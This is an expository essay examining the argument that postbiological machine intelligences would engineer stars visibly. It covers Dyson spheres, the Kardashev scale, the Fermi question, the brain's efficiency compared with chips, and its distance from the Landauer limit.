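# Non-Biological Intelligence and Visible Cosmic Engineering: An Argument and Its Assumptions

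## The argument in outline and the background it needs

The argument from non-biological intelligence to visible cosmic engineering is about extraterrestrial life and draws on physics, astronomy and the theory of machine intelligence. Its first part concerns the substrate of a mind, which is the physical material and structure that processes its information, such as neurons or transistors. Proponents hold that brains are not the most efficient substrate for thought, so technological lineages that last long enough would move to other substrates and become postbiological, meaning descended from a biological species but no longer limited to evolved biology. The second part holds that such agents would use stars, and perhaps whole galaxies, on a scale that astronomers could detect from far away. Astronomers have found no such engineering, and proponents infer that these agents are probably absent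 from the regions we can observe.

Premise by premise, the argument runs as follows.

- P1: General intelligence can run on non-biological matter.
- P2: Some non-biological substrates beat brains in ways that matter.
- P3: Lasting technological lineages move to those substrates, or something that already runs on them displaces those lineages.
- P4: At least some of the resulting agents seek far more matter and energy than a planet supplies.
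- P5: They can get it.
- P6: Their use of it is visible from far away.
- Observation: We see no such use.
- Conclusion: Such agents are absent from where we could have seen them.

### Power, starlight and waste heat

Energy is the capacity to do work, and power is the rate at which a machine or an organism uses it. One watt is one joule per second. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* that when astronomers write of a civilisation's "energy supply", they mean a power. By their figures, a star like the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and lives for some ten billion years, while humanity generates on the order of 10¹³ watts. The Sun's output is tens of trillions of times larger than our present use, and almost all of it misses the planets and escapes into space.

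Humanity's energy supply doubled in the thirty years before that paper. At the same pace, it would match all the sunlight falling on the Earth in about 400 years and the Sun's total output in about 1,350 years, after some forty-five doublings. These figures are extrapolations rather than forecasts, but they show how little time such growth could take compared with the age of a star.

A computer turns the electricity it uses into heat, which can do no further work once its surroundings are just as warm. This low-temperature remainder is called waste heat, and anything that runs for long must shed it or overheat. Shedding large amounts of it is difficult on a planet. Wright and colleagues calculate that if humans generated as much power from non-solar sources as the Earth receives in sunlight, the planet would warm by about 50 K and become almost uninhabitable. Growth beyond that point has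 to move into space, where the heat can leave as infrared radiation.

### From Dyson to Tipler

Freeman Dyson's 1960 paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* proposed that astronomers look for this heat. Dyson reasoned that industry develops very quickly compared with the ageing of stars, so any beings we observe will probably have had technology for millions of years. By then their habitat would have grown to its Malthusian limits, set by the supply of matter and energy. In a system like ours, those limits are roughly the mass of Jupiter and the output of the Sun. Growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies industry by more than 10¹² in 3,000 years, and taking Jupiter apart would take about as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's material would form a layer two or three metres thick.

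Such a layer warms until it radiates as much as it absorbs. If L is the star's output, R the radius of the sphere, T its temperature and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, then L = 4πR²σT⁴, which gives about 277 K for the Sun at that distance. An object at that temperature radiates most strongly near 10 microns, in the infrared. An astronomer would see an object as large as a planet's orbit, dark in visible light but as luminous in the infrared as the star inside it.

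It is hard to tell how firmly Dyson meant all this. Near the start of the paper, he wrote of our own solar system only as a model for what "may have happened in other systems". By the end, he wrote that "any intelligent species should be found occupying an artificial biosphere" within a few thousand years of industrialising. The two statements differ in the same way as P5 and P4. Dyson's figures give some support to the claim that there would be enough matter and energy, but they cannot show that anyone would want an artificial biosphere. For that, he relied on population pressure.

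Many readers pictured a solid shell. In reply to letters, Dyson called such a shell "mechanically impossible" and said he had meant a loose swarm of objects, each on its own orbit (Wright 2020). This is why the structure is also called a Dyson swarm, though "Dyson sphere" is more common. Dyson added that the infrared glow would not depend on how or why the swarm was built, and that an infrared excess around a star would not by itself prove intelligence.

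In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed what is now the usual scale for ranking civilisations by energy use. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) reprints the original wording, in which a Type I civilisation is close to the Earth's level at that time, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II can harness the output of its own star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III commands energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Later writers redefined Type I as using all the starlight that reaches a planet, which for the Earth is above 10¹⁷ watts. If energy use grows at 1 per cent a year, going from Kardashev's Type I to Type II takes about 3,200 years. Reaching Type III would take another 2,500 years at the same rate, but our Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so travel time would make it take much longer.

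The question attributed to Enrico Fermi is about interstellar travel. At a lunch in Los Alamos, most likely in the summer of 1950, Fermi interrupted the conversation to ask where everybody was, and his three companions understood that he meant extraterrestrials. *Where Is Everybody?*, Eric Jones's 1985 Los Alamos report, collects their memories of the lunch. Herbert York recalled that Fermi estimated the chances of earthlike planets, life and high technology, and concluded that we "ought to have been visited long ago and many times over". Fermi then suggested why we had not been visited. Interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or civilisations might not last long enough. York warned Jones that his memory of these last remarks was hazy.

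The phrase "Fermi paradox" came much later, in 1977. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argues that it is a misnomer because Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of extraterrestrials. The evidence is more mixed, because Gray's extract from York's letter begins just after the sentence about overdue visits, which comes close to the puzzle that Gray says no witness recalled. But Gray is right that Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, was the first to publish the strong conclusion that the absence of visitors shows there are no extraterrestrials to visit us.

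Hart started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He argued that if there had been others in the Galaxy, they would have achieved space travel and colonised it, as humans colonised the Earth. He sorted the rival explanations of Fact A into four groups and rejected each. To answer the view that space travel is infeasible, he calculated how much fuel a ship would need. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light has kinetic energy equal to 0.5% of its mass-energy. Fusing hydrogen releases 0.7% of the fuel's mass-energy. If the engine captures a third of that, a ship that must both speed up and slow down has to start with about nine times its own weight in fuel.

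Hart argued that aliens would have had time to arrive, because a frontier advancing at that speed would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or roughly double that with pauses between voyages, and the Galaxy is some ten billion years old. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had appeared within two million years of the first starfaring species. Hart thought explanations based on alien motives fail because they must hold for every species at every stage of its history. The last group of explanations, that visitors came and left, has the same problem, because it must explain why none of them ever stayed.

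Hart's voyagers were mostly living beings who would travel in suspended animation, have very long lives, or live in ships that housed several generations. Hart gave robots one sentence, among the "highly speculative" options. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler made them central to the argument. His vehicle was a self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, which reaches a star, mines local material, builds copies of itself and sends them on. If each probe makes two copies, thirty-seven generations yield more probes than the Galaxy's hundred billion or so stars, and the original builders need to make only the first. In a passage that Gray quotes, Tipler gave the probe intelligence "comparable to the human level". He calculated that with the rockets of the day such probes could explore or colonise the Galaxy in under 300 million years. Carl Sagan opposed Tipler's conclusion, largely on the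 principle that nothing about the Earth should be special. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that neither side clearly won.

Tipler's probe already joins the two strands, since it is both a machine mind and a means of reaching the stars. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he stated P1 bluntly, calling humans a kind of intelligent machine, "one made of organic molecules". Later writers gave such minds a motive for taking whole stars. Robert Bradbury described "Matrioshka brains", nested Dyson spheres that would use a star's light for calculation. The historian Steven Dick's "Intelligence Principle" gave a reason to expect old cultures to be machine cultures. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this sort of reasoning against reports of alien craft, in a statement quoted in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023).

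### What machine minds add

P1 to P3 are not strictly necessary for the later premises. Dyson wanted a shell that was "comfortably habitable", and a biological species with good enough machines could build one. Wright and colleagues define intelligent life for their purposes as life that can overcome local shortages by applying energy, whatever it is made of. Someone who doubts that silicon could ever think may still accept P4, P5 and P6 for biological agents. But the first three premises make the later ones more probable in three ways.

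At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip to Sirius, a near neighbour, takes 88 years by Hart's reckoning, which is why he discussed frozen passengers and families raised on board. A mind that can switch itself off for the journey needs neither. Machines can also multiply faster than animals, because a factory can build them as fast as its materials allow, while a colony of animals has to wait for its children to grow up.

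Space is also less hostile to machines. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a biologist's reply to Tipler, Ornstein (1982) observed that Tipler had replaced human-like colonists with machines because such colonists are fragile and costly to keep alive. Agents that need no air, water or soil can operate on bare rock or on an orbiting collector, so they can use a far larger share of a planetary system.

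The third addition is appetite for energy, which P2 could raise or lower. A population of animals may level off once its members have enough food and room, but computation has no such obvious stopping point, since more power allows more thinking, more copies or more memory. However, a more efficient substrate also does the same thinking on less energy, so if the old civilisation only wanted to think as much as before, it would use less energy and be harder to see. P2 therefore helps the second half of the argument only if P4 is true and efficient agents use the energy they save to do more.

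### The form of the inference

The inference is a modus tollens: if A, then B; not B; therefore not A. Here A is the presence, somewhere in view, of an agent that wants and obtains astronomical resources, and B is a visible trace. The conclusion is only that certain agents are absent from certain places. The form is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or the observation. Robert Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, objected that the step from "not observed" to "cannot exist" is formally invalid, partly because it needs a logic of possibility that ordinary propositional logic lacks. His objection is sound against anyone who claims to have proved extraterrestrials impossible, but it does not apply to this narrower conclusion.

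Gray attacks the premises of Hart's argument, which he calls a reductio ad absurdum that works only if all its tacit assumptions are true: that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy would fill quickly, that the Earth would be among the colonised worlds, and that the colonised state would last. The version based on visible engineering needs fewer of these assumptions, because a species can enclose its own star without interstellar travel, and we could notice this without anyone visiting the Earth. But it also requires P6, which Hart's argument did not.

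The observation also changes, from the absence of visitors or probes in the solar system to the absence of visible engineering in other galaxies. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of proposed signs of technology at astronomical distance, call Hart and Tipler's reasoning flawed because nobody has searched systematically for probes or traces of past visits. Tipler argues in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that we have more than an absence of evidence, because it is a fact that extraterrestrials are "not obviously present" in the solar system. He concedes a good deal with "obviously", since a dormant probe could be small. A galaxy with most of its starlight turned into heat would be much harder to overlook, and *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) reports that Type III civilisations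 are very rare in the local universe.

P4 covers only some agents, so the argument rules out only those that expand visibly. It is compatible with any number of civilisations that stay small, and saying anything about those requires reasoning with probabilities. Suppose N old lineages have arisen within view and each independently has a chance f of building something we would see. The probability of seeing nothing is (1 − f)ᴺ. If f is one in ten, that probability is 35 per cent for ten lineages and about three in 100,000 for a hundred. This calculation puts numbers on Hart's objection to explanations based on alien motives, which Wright and colleagues sharpened into the "monocultural fallacy", the mistake of applying an explanation that might suit one culture to all of them.

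The formula assumes independence, so it would fail if a single cause acted on everyone. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) prefers explanations of this kind to ones that require many separate accidents to have the same result. One of his examples is a gamma-ray burst, an explosion that could cause extinctions across a large part of the Galaxy. A physical limit that no engineering could overcome would have the same effect on the formula.

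Finally, the argument requires that builders have had enough time. Ćirković uses an estimate that Earth-like planets in the Galaxy have a median age of about 6.4 billion years, compared with roughly 4.5 billion for the Earth. The typical head start would then be near two billion years, while he gives one million to 100 million years for colonising the Galaxy. The longer head start helps the argument only if planets of that age often produced technology, and nobody knows whether they did. Distance also reduces the time available, because an astronomer looking at a galaxy 100 million light-years away sees it as it was 100 million years ago. The argument therefore does not cover builders who began there more recently than that, however large their works are now.

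## What it means for a substrate to be inefficient

Proponents often shorten P2 to the claim that brains are inefficient. "Inefficient" can refer to at least nine quantities, and a machine can do much better than a brain on one and much worse on another. Nobody can judge P2 without knowing which quantity its defender means.

| Sense of "efficient" | What it compares | Where it enters the argument |
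|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | Energy used by one elementary step, such as one switching of a transistor | P2, P4 |
| Energy per completed task | Energy used to finish a whole job to a given standard | P2, P4 |
| Speed | Time for one step, or for a whole job | P3 |
| Density | Computation per kilogram or per cubic metre | P5 |
| Learning | Experience needed to gain a skill | P1, P3 |
| Manufacture and repair | Cost of making one mind and keeping it working | P3, P5 |
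| Copying | Cost of a second mind that knows what the first one knows | P3, P5 |
| Durability | Time before it fails or loses what it has learned | P5 |
| Tolerance | Range of vacuum, cold and radiation in which it still works | P5 |

Energy per operation and energy per task are easy to confuse. The energy a task needs is the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one uses. If a machine uses a tenth as much energy per operation as a brain but needs a thousand times as many operations, it uses a hundred times as much energy on the task. Two people can then quote correct figures and disagree about which substrate is more efficient, because one is measuring energy per operation and the other energy per task.

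The later premises depend more on some of these quantities than on others. Tipler's probes had to copy themselves and survive the voyage, but they did not have to think fast, because their lineage had a million years to spare. Speed of thought matters more for P3, where faster minds might compete with slower ones on the same planet.

### Where brains do well and badly

Brains have an advantage over chips in manufacture and repair. A human brain grows from a single cell, with food as its raw material and no factory, and its cells replace their own worn-out proteins for decades. Making a modern chip requires a supply chain that spans several continents, and the chip cannot repair a broken transistor. The brain's capacity for repair is also limited, since adults replace few of the neurons they lose.

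People also learn from much less data. A child hears roughly a hundred million words by the early teens, while the largest language models train on more than ten trillion, about 100,000 times as many. This comparison slightly overstates the human advantage, because evolution had already shaped the child's brain. It also ignores that a trained model can be copied as many times as the hardware allows. Each copy starts with everything the model learned, whereas each child has to learn from scratch. With more than 100,000 copies, the model has used fewer training words per copy than a child hears.

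A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram, yet the bee finds its way through mazes about as well as a mammal does, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms if it followed the usual rodent pattern, because rodent neurons get larger as the brain does and most primate neurons do not. Both brains use the same kind of cell, so the thirtyfold difference in weight comes from structure.

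Brains are inefficient in their wiring. A neuron sends signals along a thin fibre called an axon, and a wider axon carries them faster. But doubling the width doubles the energy use and increases the speed by only about 40 per cent, as expected if speed grows with the square root of width. By that rule, a signal ten times as fast needs an axon a hundred times as wide, with ten thousand times the cross-section. Larger brains therefore use a larger share of their volume for axons, but signals still take longer to cross the brain, more than a hundred times as long in an elephant as in a bee.

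The cables can't be shortened by making everything smaller, because thinner axons would be too noisy. Neurons produce their pulses with ion channels, protein valves that thermal motion can flip open or shut. A signal is reliable only if it depends on many channels, and a thin axon has room for few. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at about 150 to 200 nanometres across, because the accidental opening of one channel can then set off a false pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain are close to that width and probably misfire about six times a second. Stiffer channels would misfire less but take more energy to operate.

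Chips face a similar trade-off. Scientific American notes that a single stray boron atom can change how a transistor with features below 10 nanometres behaves. But engineers who reach such a limit can switch to another material or design, while evolution has to modify the nervous system that animals already have.

In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider makes the case for machines on copying, durability and tolerance of harsh conditions. An AI can run in several places at once, be backed up and modified, and survive conditions that are hard on living things, including interstellar travel. The skull and the body's metabolism limit a brain's size, but not a computer's. Tolerance is the clearest of these advantages. The two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, carried working computers into interstellar space, while the only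 organisms known to survive exposure to vacuum do so in a dormant or nearly dormant state.

It is less clear whether machines are more durable than brains. Few computers run for as long as a human brain does, and cosmic rays corrupt the memory of chips that lack shielding or error correction. But the failure of any one device matters little if what it learned has been backed up, which no one can yet do for a brain.

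### Whether only living tissue could think

All of this assumes P1, that general intelligence can run on non-biological matter. The philosophical case for P1 usually starts from multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines this as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind, such as pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain being one physical state in a human and a different one in a Martian or a robot. Philosophers used the thesis to argue against the theory that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state, and for functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does.

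Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, allows for two versions of the thesis. In one, different physical things actually realise the same mental kind, and in the other it is only possible that they do. P1 requires only the second version, and only for intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems and carry out plans, whereas much of the resistance to multiple realisability is about consciousness.

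*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), for example, rejects the idea that consciousness is a pattern that could move from one material to another. On its account, a conscious system must show the marks of autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces and maintains itself. A system based on silicon or sulphur instead of carbon would qualify if it maintained itself in the right way, although the paper reports no known evidence that such a system is possible.

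*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a more general account of such views. We can describe a mind at several levels, from its full physics up to the functions of the whole organism, and each higher level leaves out detail from the one below. A theory that ties consciousness to a substrate holds that some of this detail, such as the chemistry, is necessary for consciousness. This requirement leaves fewer ways to build a conscious mind, but still more than one.

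John Searle's Chinese room, the best-known argument that computation is not enough for a mind, is compatible with P1 for a different reason. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that the written answers pass for a native speaker's. He concluded that running a program is not the same as understanding. But the answers in his example are still good, and an agent that could design a working Dyson swarm without understanding it could still produce the swarm. Schneider goes further in the Nautilus essay and suggests that the most intelligent systems may not be conscious at all, since a mind that has mastered everything may not need slow, deliberate attention. If so, this matters a great deal for how we should feel about a postbiological universe, but it doesn't affect whether we could see one.

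*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) raises an objection that does concern intelligence. It denies that intelligence is strictly independent of its substrate, because an algorithm can be logically valid on some hardware and still waste energy there. It argues that systems that rely heavily on irreversible computation, in which each step destroys information, do badly over long periods, and that brains partly avoid this through coordinated oscillations. This is compatible with P1, since an intelligence that wastes energy is still an intelligence. The objection matters more for P2. If different substrates suit different algorithms, silicon could be better for speed and copying but still use more energy than a brain when it runs the kind of process a brain runs.

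### Present AI as evidence

The most direct support for P1 comes from machines that already do intellectual work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects that professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good, by the standard of what a reasonable client would accept.

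In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. By mid-2026 the leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent and two other leading models about 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and its twin Mythos 5.2 also solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

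The rise is more informative for P1 than any one score, because a low score alone could be blamed on silicon. Thirteen months after the 2.5 per cent result in 2025, the best score was more than sixteen times higher and the models still ran on silicon chips, so the material cannot have been what held the earlier agents back. Part of the gain came from better supporting software, such as a second agent that criticises the first one's work, but that software also runs on silicon.

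The remaining gap is large. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, and the two leading models averaged 65 per cent on the scoring rubric. Hong (2026) tried newer models the following month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

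Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He asked it to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the scholarship, but the first version was joyless and the second was childish. Mollick had to point out each fault, which the model then fixed within minutes.

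Most of these tests also leave out the physical world. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour and projects that involve dealing with other people, but dismantling planets would require a great deal of physical labour. Some early evidence on physical tasks comes from Anthropic's report, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the model controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for robots, although it had not trained on some of the robotics tasks it can now do.

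No existing system shows that everything a human mind does can run on a chip. But anyone who denies P1 now has to name an ability that silicon cannot support and give a reason that does not also apply to the many abilities silicon systems have recently gained. The fact that no system has the ability yet is a weaker reason now than it was in 2025, when it was already weak.

### The factor of 10,000

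Claims that machines could outperform brains often begin with speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the calculation. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, while a fast neuron fires about a hundred times. If reproducing the effect of one spike takes 1,000 sequential switchings, the machine can reproduce the effects of a million spikes in a second, which makes it 10,000 times faster than the neuron. Schneider puts the peak rate of neurons at 200 spikes a second, which reduces the factor to 5,000.

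The 1,000 switchings are sequential steps, and critics who read them as a count of transistors have misread the claim. *If Anyone Builds It* allows hundreds of transistors for the state of each neuron, all working at once. It also states that the estimate excludes a full simulation of a neuron's chemistry and the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire, although according to the site, it would be surprising if that decision needed well over a thousand sequential steps.

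A deeper objection is that nobody knows how many spikes a thought takes, or whether spikes are the right unit to count. A neuron may do much of its work in its branches, between spikes. People can also name a familiar object in about half a second, which leaves time for perhaps fifty spikes in sequence, so very many neurons must be working in parallel. A machine has to match that parallelism before its faster switching helps.

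A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose one stage of thinking takes D steps in sequence, each made up of W operations that could all happen together. If a machine can do P operations at once, at r steps a second, the stage takes at least

time = (D / r) × max(1, W / P).

The factor of 10,000 comes from D / r alone, with D at 1,000 and r at a billion. It holds only if P is at least W, so that the machine has enough hardware for the whole width of the computation. A machine with a ten-thousandth of the necessary hardware would think no faster than a person.

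Even with enough processors, moving data to them can slow computation. In a brain, synapses both store learned information and help process signals, while most AI chips keep a model's parameters in separate memory and fetch them as needed. Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of parameters, and the chip must read all of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word). At three terabytes a second, this takes about 33 milliseconds per token, during which a transistor could switch 33 million times.

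Defenders of the comparison reply that brains move information slowly too. Signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second in the fastest axons and at more than half the speed of light in wires, which is over a million times faster. At 100 metres a second, a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. For a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster, the equivalent delay is 150 nanoseconds, long enough for a signal in a wire to travel about 22 metres. The machine could therefore fill a large hall and still have no more delay, relative to its speed of thought, than a brain has.

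This is a good answer on delay, but it does less for the problem of volume, because a fast signal does not help if there are too few wires to carry all the data. Designers can put memory next to the processors, or divide a model among many chips so that each has less to read, and nothing known in physics rules out going much further. These are reasons to expect large gains from better hardware, but they do not justify the book's more specific claim that a 10,000-fold gain is available on the hardware of 2025.

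Present systems are fast in some ways and slow in others, so there is no single ratio between the speed of a machine's thinking and a person's. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements by an independent testing firm, lists an output speed of 103 tokens a second, around thirty times as fast as people talk. Yet at the max setting the model averages 44 minutes and $26.54 for each task in the firm's main set of tests, because it writes so much before it finishes. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents complete in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours, such as coding and digital art, but fail at others that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

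The comparison of switching speeds is still useful for P2 because it shows that brains are built from slow parts and that much faster ones are possible. However, it cannot show how much of that extra speed a working mind could use.

### Cells by design

Some possible substrates are neither brains nor chips. Engineers might redesign neurons to fire faster or carry signals with less energy. They might grow organoids, small clusters of brain tissue made from stem cells, and connect them as processors. They might also join living tissue to electronics, or build machines out of individual molecules, as cells already do.

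Schneider prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because "the contrast between biological and synthetic is not very sharp". One of her examples is a creature that becomes superintelligent through enhanced neural minicolumns, the small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. Few people would call it an AI, but it would have gone beyond the limits of evolved biology. Another is computronium, matter arranged to compute as much as possible, made entirely from biological materials.

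Redesigned neurons and organoids would avoid some of the brain's limits but not others. A rack of organoids does not have to fit inside a skull, and a pump can supply it with more nutrients than a digestive system could. But as long as its cells use ordinary ion channels, its axons cannot be much thinner than the width Laughlin calculated, and it needs water, warmth and a steady supply of nutrients. A redesigned channel might change the balance between noise and energy use, but by Laughlin's reasoning it would probably not remove the trade-off.

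The neurons in a hybrid mind limit how much electronics can speed it up. If a share s of a task still has to pass through neurons, the whole task can speed up by a factor of at most 1/s, however fast the electronics are. This is known in computer architecture as Amdahl's law. A mind that leaves a tenth of its work to living tissue could be at most ten times as fast as one made wholly of tissue. This limit might not matter to a hybrid that wanted electronics only for extra memory, but one that wanted speed would have a reason to replace its remaining tissue.

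Molecular machines are the hardest to classify. A ribosome, which assembles proteins inside a cell, is one example. A designed device made of proteins might share life's chemistry but otherwise have nothing in common with a brain. Such a device would be a new substrate even if every molecule in it came from a living thing, because a substrate includes structure as well as material.

These cases distinguish the claim that evolved brains are not optimal from the claim that nothing made of cells could be. There is good evidence for the first claim, at least on speed, copying and tolerance of space, and the history of brains gives a reason to expect it. Brains evolved from the materials available, in bodies that had to be born and find enough to eat. Scientific American reports that apes with 20 to 40 billion neurons may already spend up to eight hours a day looking for food, and that the neuroscientist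 Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks humans could support more neurons only because they learned to cook. Foraging time limits how many neurons an ape can feed, but it does not limit thinking matter in general.

The best evidence on the other side is convergent evolution. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth finds the same basic circuits for smell, vision and navigation in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals, although their brains look quite different. This may mean that the design is the best possible. But convergence can show at most that it is the best design for neurons in animals under the usual pressures, because wires were never an option in any of these lineages.

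The second claim is much harder to support, because it would have to hold for every cell that anyone could ever design, but the argument does not depend on it. If redesigned tissue turned out to be the best substrate, P2 would be false as worded, because it refers to non-biological substrates. The old lineages would still be postbiological and could still want a star's worth of power, though in space they would face the same difficulties as any other living colonists.

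## How close the brain is to the physical limits on energy

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that some steps in computing require. For energy, unlike speed or durability, we can therefore ask how far the brain falls short of the best that any substrate could do. Published estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to a factor of tens of billions. Most of that range comes from differences in what each author counts. Very little comes from disagreement about how much power the brain uses, which physiologists know fairly well.

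### The cost of erasing a bit

The Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, is the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit. Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0, whatever it held before.

1. Before the reset, the bit may be in either of two states. Afterwards it is certainly in one.
2. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The bit's entropy therefore falls from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero.
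3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at absolute temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

At body temperature (310 K), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, known as the Landauer limit, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives the more exact figure of 2.968 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer could erase more bits per joule.

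This minimum energy applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0. It loses information because three different pairs of inputs give 0, so nobody can work out from a 0 which pair went in. A gate that swaps two bits loses nothing, because a second swap undoes the first, and *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) puts its minimum energy at zero. The limit is therefore an amount of energy per erased bit, and calculating the minimum for a thought also requires knowing how many bits the thought erases.

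### Twenty watts

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses 20 per cent of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). In an adult, that is about 20 watts. In infants, the brain's share of the body's energy use is close to half.

A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and each passes a signal about once a second on average. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second gives between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, which is 7 million to 70 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

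Adding up the energy of individual events gives a similar answer. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, reports an estimate by Karlheinz Meier that starts from ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. A synaptic transmission uses about 10⁵ ATP molecules and a spike about 10⁹, and each molecule supplies 10⁻¹⁹ joules. With 10¹⁵ transmissions and 10¹¹ spikes a second, the transmissions need 10 watts and the spikes another 10. The total matches the brain's 20 watts a little too neatly, since every input is a round number, but the energy per event is probably right to within a factor of ten or so.

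*Information thermodynamics* (2024) gives a lower figure, about 10⁵ kT to send one bit through a chemical synapse, and about 5 × 10⁶ kT for a synapse to learn one. The figure for sending covers only the transmission itself, whereas dividing the brain's whole 20 watts among events also includes the energy used for upkeep. By the figures Sandberg cites, neurons and their supporting cells use 38 per cent of the brain's energy just to maintain their resting voltage, compared with about 13 per cent for spikes.

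### Why the estimates disagree

Most published comparisons fit one formula. If a brain uses power P, performs R operations a second and erases b bits in each operation, then

gap = P / (R × b × kT ln 2),

where the gap is the number of times by which the brain exceeds the Landauer limit. P can hardly vary by more than a factor of seven, between 20 watts for the whole organ and about 3 watts for signalling alone. R and b are much less certain. The table applies the formula to the simple count of synaptic events, to two of Sandberg's calculations, and to estimates from Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, and Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*.

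| What the estimate counts | Operations a second | Bits erased by each | Power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 1 | 20 W | 7 million to 70 million |
| Arithmetic thought to match the brain (Sharma) | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 1 | 20 W | 70,000 to 7 million |
| Arithmetic in a theoretical model of the brain (Ma and Guo) | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 128 | 3 W | 1.26 |
| Steps needed to simulate ion currents (Sandberg) | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 | 20 W | 7 |
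| Information lost as neurons fire (Sandberg) | 10¹¹ | 1 | 20 W | 70 billion |

Sharma's paper estimates how much machine thinking each of Kardashev's types could support, and finds a gap of roughly six orders of magnitude between the brain and the physical limit. Sharma measures the brain's work in floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers like 3.14) and the limit in erased bits, and warns that the two are not strictly comparable because one operation involves many bits. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses between N and N log N bits, which is 64 to 384 bits for 64-bit numbers. If each operation erases 128 bits, Sharma's central estimate of the gap shrinks from about 700,000 to about 5,500.

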